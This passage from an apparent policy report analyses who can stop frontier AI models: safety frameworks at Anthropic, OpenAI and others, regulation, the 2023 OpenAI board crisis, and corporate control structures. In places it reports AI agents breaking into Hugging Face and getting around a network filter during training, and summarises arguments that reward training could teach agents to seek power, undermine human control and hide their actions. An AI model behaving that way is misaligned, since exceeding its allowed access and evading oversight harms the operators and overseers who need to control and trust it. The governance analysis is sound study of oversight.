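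*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies which measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. If five companies in turn each launch a more dangerous model that raises the success rate by two points, each increase looks small, but the total increase is ten points.

Anthropic's rule doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role. The RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy, so one of the two officials whose authority the rule limits may also decide when it applies. Anthropic handles a similar question better elsewhere in the policy. Some Risk Reports must go to an outside reviewer if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust determines that the public version leaves out too much. The same rule for marginal risk would let directors or trustees demand a say without first persuading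 the people they are supposed to check.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had a stricter rule for more than two years. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The pledge left some flexibility, because under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if the company found that a model needed stronger safeguards than it could immediately supply, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

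Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with public goals, regular Risk Reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for every developer, and it makes no unconditional promise to follow those recommendations itself.

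Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

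"Highly capable" has a demanding definition here. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. A model like L4, which is dangerous because it can break into networks, might not qualify.

These promises also don't cover a very plausible case. Suppose Larkfield and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival is careless. Larkfield has no lead, and not all of its competitors have good safeguards, so under rules like Anthropic's it would have no duty to delay. Managers would feel the most pressure to continue in this kind of race.

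Anthropic gave up its promise to stop developing a dangerous model, but it can still choose to stop. Some press accounts overstated the change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model. In April 2026 Anthropic added wording to make clearer that it can still stop, and in the current version it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when none of its commitments applies.

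The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's board could always amend the policy, so the old pledge was less firm than it sounded. But under it, a safety researcher who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a rule requiring work to stop, and anyone who disagreed had to show that the safeguards were good enough or openly change the rule. Now she has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) that work should stop.

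Later versions gave the trust more power and narrowed what most employees can read. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, version 3.2 in April entitled the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. Version 3.4 in July ended the requirement to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some material is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

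The chief executive and the RSO, who apply the policy most often, also draft and propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust. The two officials produced five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were only clarifications, but directors who see a new draft every few weeks may find it hard to spot the important ones.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

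The frameworks that the other three companies published in 2025 gave less detail about who decides. At Google DeepMind, staff had to draw up a response plan when a model reached an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability, and a corporate governance body had to approve the plan. The company named several councils that might approve it, including its own AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google, but did not specify which one would act in a given case. At Meta, research teams, product teams and other reviewers assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI planned to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but did not clearly identify who would approve a release.

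The table compares the decision procedures in each company's framework as of the date shown. "Not specified" means the framework did not clearly name anyone, although a company's directors can usually overrule its managers under ordinary company law. Later versions of the frameworks may give more detail, because a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to describe their internal governance.

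| Company and date | Prepares the case | Reviews it | Decides | Can overrule | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff who test models and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board; its safety committee can halt a release | Safety committee, which can demand reports |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Colleagues, usually with some outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Board; it and the trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and trust |
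| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who draw up the response plan | One of several councils | The same council | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Google DeepMind's arrangement looks the most collective, since a council decides instead of one or two executives. But a council of managers who report to the same chief executive might be no more independent than he is.

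### How outside raters scored the rules

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. It drew the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

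Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The low scores therefore don't only reflect an unreasonably high standard, because companies could triple the median by copying one another's best practices.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the imaginary company would score 75. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not yet exist. If so, developers have less excuse for weak governance than for their other shortcomings.

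The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. The researchers found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or could veto it.

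The scores are based on companies' written commitments, which the researchers acknowledge may not match what the companies do. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgment. A company could therefore score well for describing a risk officer who never opposes anything, or get no credit for a powerful safety chief whose role it had not written down. Anthropic's scores also predate its February 2026 policy rewrite, which kept the RSO but dropped the pledge to pause. A new assessment might therefore move its scores for governance and for treating risk in different directions.

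### What the law requires

The European Union and California require large developers to write down how they manage the most serious risks, but neither requires them to give their safety staff a veto.

In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. They must also assign responsibility for serious risks at several levels. Someone has to oversee how the company manages these risks, executives have to own them, and other people have to monitor the work and provide assurance that it is effective. The company must give all of them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI concerned the last of these. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

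California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. A framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows its own procedures, and it must cover models used only inside the company. SaferAI's researchers note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

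That penalty could discourage companies from publishing precise rules. If Larkfield publishes a rule that its head of safety testing classifies every model, and the chief executive then does it himself, the violation is easy to prove. If it publishes only that "appropriate leaders" will review the classification, almost any review would comply. The fine is also tiny compared with the value of the largest developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at about $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, and $1 million is less than a millionth of that. The embarrassment of a public finding would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

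OpenAI (2026) responded to both sets of rules in May by publishing a separate Frontier Governance Framework. The company said this document explains how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its decisions. Finding out who can stop an OpenAI model therefore requires reading both documents and the company's commitments on the board committee's powers.

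### Who stopped OpenAI's training in 2026?

Several decisions OpenAI made in August and September 2026 show how little the public learns about the use of these procedures. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, for models it intended to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of software tools.

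At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

It is publicly known that OpenAI made these decisions, but not which body inside the company was responsible. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the SAG would have advised and the chief executive or his delegate would have decided. The Safety and Security Committee could also have halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Public accounts don't show whether the SAG recommended shelving the model, whether executives at first resisted, or whether the committee used its veto or indicated that it would.

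The implications depend on why the company shelved the model. If the researchers persuaded the chief executive, advice was enough in this case. If the committee overruled him, the case would be strong evidence that a company needs a veto. The managers might also have shelved the model mainly because they feared lawsuits or new regulation after the summer's incidents, in which case neither advice nor a veto may have mattered much. The decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes hold back a valuable model, but it isn't yet clear which internal arrangement led to it.

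The training pauses are harder still to match to the written rules. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability, so the rules may have required a pause in training or executives may have chosen it. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It did not name anyone outside management who had to agree. If the rules had required the safety committee's consent to resume, training would have stayed paused by default.

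The company could clear up much of this, without revealing anything sensitive, by publishing which body made each decision, what the SAG had recommended and when the committee first heard about the problem. It would be reassuring if executives had always followed the SAG's advice, provided some of that advice was unwelcome.

### Anthropic's delay

Two months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that his company had also delayed training its next model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the first stage of training would not begin before January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic planned to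 use the time to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they follow people's intentions and values. More than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, were moving from teams that build models to safety and security work.

The news reports differ on how much Anthropic stopped. Scripps News described both the training delay and a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while other accounts focused on the training. All of them report that Amodei announced the decision on the company's behalf, and none mentions a board vote, a decision by the RSO or any involvement by the trust.

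Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no safety or security incident had triggered it. It is less clear whether any rule triggered it. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article written by AI and reviewed by a human editor, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. This second-hand account is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish a link between the activation and the delay.

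If the delay was voluntary, it is consistent with the policy in force since February. Management may pause and, by the same logic, resume whenever it sees fit. The directors and trustees would be guaranteed a say over resuming only if the Risk Report covering the decision relied heavily on marginal risk. An argument that rivals had kept training during the delay would seem to count as one based on marginal risk, if the RSO interpreted the policy that way.

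Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is evidence against the idea that a listed company's shareholders will always punish a pause. It does not establish that investors reward caution, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and the delay was only six weeks. A year's delay while a competitor released something better would be a harder test.

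### Who approves internal use?

None of these decisions fully determines who may use a new model inside the company. Stix and colleagues propose splitting oversight of internal use between two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor how employees use a model and enforce the company's rules through technical checks and human review. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about whether to deploy a model internally.

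Had Larkfield followed the proposal over the past six weeks, staff would have had to test L4 for "scheming" (covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share) before any engineer could use it to write code. They would also have written a document setting out its capabilities, test results and safeguards. The overseeing board would then have decided who could use L4 and for what purposes. It might have allowed ten engineers to use it on ordinary software but nobody to use it on the training code for L5. The team would have watched for breaches, and the company would have shared important findings with selected employees and government agencies.

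Stix and colleagues present this as a first prototype. OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during training and evaluation, before anyone needed to approve them for ordinary work, so a board that reviewed only internal deployment could have missed those incidents. To cover them, the board would need authority over tests and training runs that give a model access to real networks, which would mean many more decisions and probably a larger staff.

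The other difficulty is keeping the overseeing board independent. If the chief executive appoints the board and can override it, it is no more independent than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Internal use also creates a particular conflict of interest, because the people who would have to restrict a model benefit when it speeds up research.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Employees may therefore have been using the model for weeks before outsiders can read about it.

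In November Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Nolan reported that Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful than its predecessors.

The advantage of a waiting period over a committee is that nobody has to win an argument for the delay to happen. But the delay only helps if somebody examines the model during those days, recognises a problem and has the power to extend the wait. A 14-day wait would have ended long before OpenAI's engineers understood the significance of their agents' unauthorised traffic.

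## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

A board's strongest power over a company's managers is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors used it on Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. By the night of 21 November he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The directors gave way, without any court order, because the company depended on people and resources they did not control.

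### A board without shareholders

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit company in which Microsoft and others had invested. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. Nonprofits have no owners, so these directors owed their loyalty to OpenAI's mission and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

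Schizer was a paid expert for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from that lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, because Musk's claims were about the charity's mission and money.

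Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board. It had approval rights over mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. Investors' profits were capped, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was too high to constrain them much. The directors could therefore ignore investors' interests, while almost everyone else involved had financial reasons to want the company to grow.

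### From dismissal to reinstatement

The board had six members. Two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

Sutskever said under oath in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until departures from the board left a majority that was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying persistently and setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

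On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the dismissal and named Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They were four of the board's six members, the smallest possible majority. They told Murati that night.

At noon California time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman he was being removed and announced publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had warned Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay as an executive. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research and several other researchers.

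By Saturday the directors were negotiating. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that they had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back. Meanwhile, Microsoft prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him. Sutskever testified that the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost at once. Microsoft's approval rights would probably have let it block a merger anyway.

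On Sunday 19 November, the directors stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

The staff letter followed on Monday, and by the end of the day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft's subsidiary unless the directors appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and all resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, four days after voting for the dismissal.

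On Tuesday 21 November, Altman proposed a new board made up of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. OpenAI announced his return that night. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after an outside investigation.

### What the directors objected to

The directors' stated complaint was about honesty, and their later accounts are consistent with it. Toner said in 2024 that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 she testified to a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause", involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed.

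The directors distrusted Altman on several subjects, including safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that they learned he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, from which he claimed not to benefit. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's view about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. This complaint is not evidence that the directors thought the model was dangerous or wanted to slow its release, because an executive can mislead a board about a safety review even if everyone agrees that the model is harmless.

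The law firm WilmerHale conducted the independent review that Taylor later cited in his reply to Toner. Working for the new board, it interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, it found that a loss of trust had caused the dismissal, rather than concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board's statement of 17 November had accurately given the directors' reasons, which supports their sincerity but does not establish that Altman had been dishonest. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

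OpenAI did not release the full report, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale separated distrust about safety processes from concern about safety itself. Altman had also proposed that Taylor handle the investigation. But the arrangement was not necessarily friendly to Altman, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who considered Summers "mercurial", warned him that Summers would be deciding his future.

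Altman denies the central accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he attributed some of the conflict to misunderstandings. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about ChatGPT's release.

Some of the evidence against Altman was second-hand. Sutskever admitted under oath that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and that he hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. He had believed what Murati told him. She stood by her criticisms in 2026 and testified that Altman had sometimes been deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she called her concerns "completely management related".

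Personal motives may have played a part. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, sent to colleagues two days after the dismissal, in which he wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Toner had also quarrelled with management. She had published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and had at one point supported her leaving. These conflicts could have made the directors readier to believe the accusations against Altman, but they don't make the accusations false. The directors probably did lose trust in what Altman told them, though it is much less certain that they were right to.

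### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors could choose the chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person. Many employees also had a great deal of money at stake. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity (shares they had not yet fully earned). That averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although the actual amounts must have varied enormously. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports a higher total of up to $29 billion.

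Microsoft's offer greatly strengthened the employees' threat. Resigning could otherwise have meant losing their shares and scattering among rival companies, but the offer let them leave together and expect to keep most of what they had. Nobody knows how many would have left, since the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign". But the directors had to plan for losing nearly the whole company.

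Microsoft also supplied the computing power. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that his company could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had diverted scarce resources from its own AI teams. A new chief executive would therefore have needed Microsoft's cooperation to train the next model. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and he may not have needed to, because his offer protected Microsoft whether or not Altman returned. He testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to keep OpenAI's people from joining Google or Musk's company, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

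Unlike an ordinary board, the directors could defend letting the company collapse, because closing a company that endangered humanity could serve the nonprofit's mission. According to the staff letter, they told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever remembered Toner making a similar remark when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman. But the employees were threatening to continue their research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no say. If the directors had let OpenAI collapse, the work would have continued without their oversight.

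The directors could have explained why they dismissed Altman, but they barely did, even in private. Murati and other executives gave them thirty minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from them either. The employees complained in their letter that the board had not given enough evidence that Altman lacked candour, as Fung reported for CNN.

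The directors may have stayed silent partly because their evidence would have exposed Murati and Sutskever. They needed at least one of the two to speak up, but neither did so publicly. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision legitimate before she would serve as interim chief executive, and never told her own team that her complaints had contributed to it. "She didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner said. The directors also faced pressure from inside the company. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner had accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her.

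### Was the board too weak, or did it act badly?

The directors already had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, so more legal authority would not have helped them. Their weaknesses were practical, and a company would have to address these before a crisis. For example, OpenAI could have asked Microsoft, its main supplier, to promise not to recruit OpenAI employees during a leadership dispute. Microsoft might have refused, and such a promise might have been hard to enforce, but without one Microsoft could hire everyone who opposed the board.

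There is good evidence that the directors also acted badly. WilmerHale found that they had moved too quickly for a full inquiry, had given important stakeholders no notice and had not let Altman answer their concerns. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Shear's promise to hire an independent investigator came only after the dismissal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

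The directors' best defence is that a slower process might never have reached a vote. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". This explains the secrecy before Friday noon, but not why the directors gave no examples afterwards or why they relied on Murati without making sure she would defend the decision in public. If they had asked her and she had refused, they would have known on Thursday that the plan was in trouble.

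Better preparation would probably have won over some employees, but it might not have won over enough, because the shares, Altman's popularity and Microsoft's offer would have remained.

### Measures short of dismissal

A board that can respond to misconduct only by dismissing someone may tolerate a lot of it. Suppose dismissing Larkfield's chief executive would do 100 units of damage, and each fact he withholds from the directors does 15. If the directors can only dismiss him or do nothing, they will let the first omission pass, and perhaps several more. If they could instead have the head of safety testing report to them directly, and this did 5 units of damage, it would be worth doing after the first omission.

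Toner's account fits this pattern. She said that Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, so the board took no action for years before firing him, the most drastic step available to it.

The directors probably had legal options short of removal, since a board that can dismiss a chief executive can normally also restrict one. They could have put Altman on leave during an investigation, required their written consent for major releases, or hired staff to check what he told them. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not require removal is compatible with any of these. But a consent rule would not have worked if Altman had failed to mention a release, so the board would have needed its own source of information first. In March 2024 the new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and added committees. These changes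 may help directors learn about problems sooner, though they don't give the board any new penalties.

Measures milder than dismissal can set off the same revolt. On 17 November, the directors removed Brockman from the board but let him keep his job. He quit the same day, though he was also reacting to Altman's dismissal. An executive with a loyal staff and another job waiting can treat a restriction as a reason to leave.

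### Were staff and investors a legitimate check?

One could see the outcome as a check that worked. The directors did not answer to shareholders or voters, and 97 per cent of employees, who knew the company best, thought the board had made a serious mistake. Employees could also reasonably object to a board that would neither explain itself nor rule out the company's destruction. If the directors were wrong about Altman, the revolt corrected an error that nobody else could have corrected quickly.

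But the employees, though able to say whether they wanted to work for Altman, were poorly placed to judge the accusation, because most of them could not know what he had told the board. Their decision was also not wholly independent of him. Before the board received the letter, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Altman has said that he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back, but thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, considers this account inconsistent with a later New Yorker investigation.

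People with so much to gain from the company's growth can't be relied on as a check when the question is whether that growth has become too dangerous. Their financial interest doesn't prove that the signatories were insincere. Sutskever, who held shares, testified that on the weekend after the dismissal he was not worried about losing them.

Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors is a clearer case of self-interest. Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella for his views, and he objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Scott's response to Greene was a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Neither candidate joined it, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024.

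## How is control divided at the top of OpenAI and Anthropic?

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive but lacked the power to make the dismissal last. OpenAI and Anthropic have since restructured the oversight of management in different ways. Each has a group whose job is to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. OpenAI's group appoints every director of the operating company, and a committee of its members can stop a particular model. Anthropic's group chooses most of the directors but normally has no vote on any model.

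In the dispute over L4, with eleven days until launch, a body that can stop releases could act with one decision, while a body that can only change the board would have to find a new director, appoint her and hope she votes as expected. Once appointed, she owes her duties to the company and its stockholders, no matter who chose her.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, when it completed a recapitalisation that restructured its ownership. Investors exchanged their capped profit rights for ordinary, uncapped shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

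The foundation owns only 26 per cent of the PBC, but controls it through a separate right to appoint all of its directors. It can also veto major transactions, according to Fried and Reiter, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can block any of the PBC's actions "relating to safety and security". This wording seems to cover more than launches, and could include starting a training run or letting engineers use an untested model.

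State attorneys general oversee what happens to charities' assets. Delaware's had a say over the recapitalisation because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI is based there. Neither opposed it once OpenAI had given them written commitments. The memorandum with California requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. It also lets the SSC's chair, who is not a director of the PBC, observe the PBC's board meetings. Enforcing these commitments depends on a state official finding out about a breach and choosing to act. An employee who thought the directors had weighed revenue in a safety decision could complain to an attorney general, but probably couldn't sue.

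The foundation is less independent of the PBC than its powers suggest. Fried and Reiter found that it had appointed all of its own directors to the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC. When OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight body in September 2024, the committee's other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. After the recapitalisation, all three also sat on the PBC's board.

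This overlap helps because directors who sit on both boards know the business, and the two boards are unlikely to clash. But a second board adds little protection if its members have just voted on the first. They have little legal reason to change their minds, because both boards must consider the same mission on safety questions.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano, known for his work on AI alignment, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, so he can hear its directors discuss a model before he votes on whether the committee should block it.

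In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

Christiano argues that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI researchers. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements. He thinks that within six months of full automation, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in nearly a decade. He also argues that companies reward AI agents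 for success during training, which could teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He believes recent incidents make this more than a theoretical possibility. Rapid progress would leave people less time to correct the problem.

He joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, including by slowing development where necessary. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

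Madison wanted officials to have a personal motive to use their powers, and Christiano seems to have one. A committee member who sees a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year will probably demand stronger evidence before a launch than one who considers the danger remote. Christiano also knows Anthropic's arrangement, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* listed him in 2023 as a member of its trust. But he can't block anything without persuading other committee members, and most of the 2024 members also sat on the board they might have to overrule.

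### Three votes against five

To see what the overlap does, suppose Larkfield has OpenAI's structure. Its foundation has nine directors, seven of whom also make up the PBC's board. The five-member safety committee consists of the two foundation directors without PBC seats and three who have them.

The PBC's board votes five to two to release L4. One of the two dissenters sits on the safety committee and votes with its two members from outside the PBC, so the committee blocks the release three to two. The PBC's board cannot overrule the committee.

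The five could still get their way through the foundation's board, where they hold five of the nine seats. A board can normally change the membership of its committees, so they could replace one of the three objectors and ask the committee to vote again. The risk of objections from the attorneys general or of publicity might deter them, but inside the company, the committee would keep its veto only while the majority allowed it.

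If only two of the nine foundation directors sat on the PBC's board and both wanted to release L4, they would still need three more votes from directors who had taken no part in the PBC's decision. Reducing the overlap would therefore protect the committee's veto without expanding its formal powers.

The shareholders can't replace anyone in this example. The foundation appoints the PBC's directors, and its own directors choose their successors. The foundation's directors can formally outlast any chief executive or investor, as OpenAI's directors could in 2023. The SSC gives them a milder option than OpenAI's directors had. Stopping L4 for ten weeks would cost Larkfield some revenue, whereas dismissing a popular chief executive could lead most of its staff to leave.

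### Five kinds of share at Anthropic

Anthropic published its control arrangements in a registration statement, which American companies file before selling shares to the public. It filed the statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the sale of about 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. Technology companies including Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

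The company has five classes of common stock, and it sold only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9 per cent of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |
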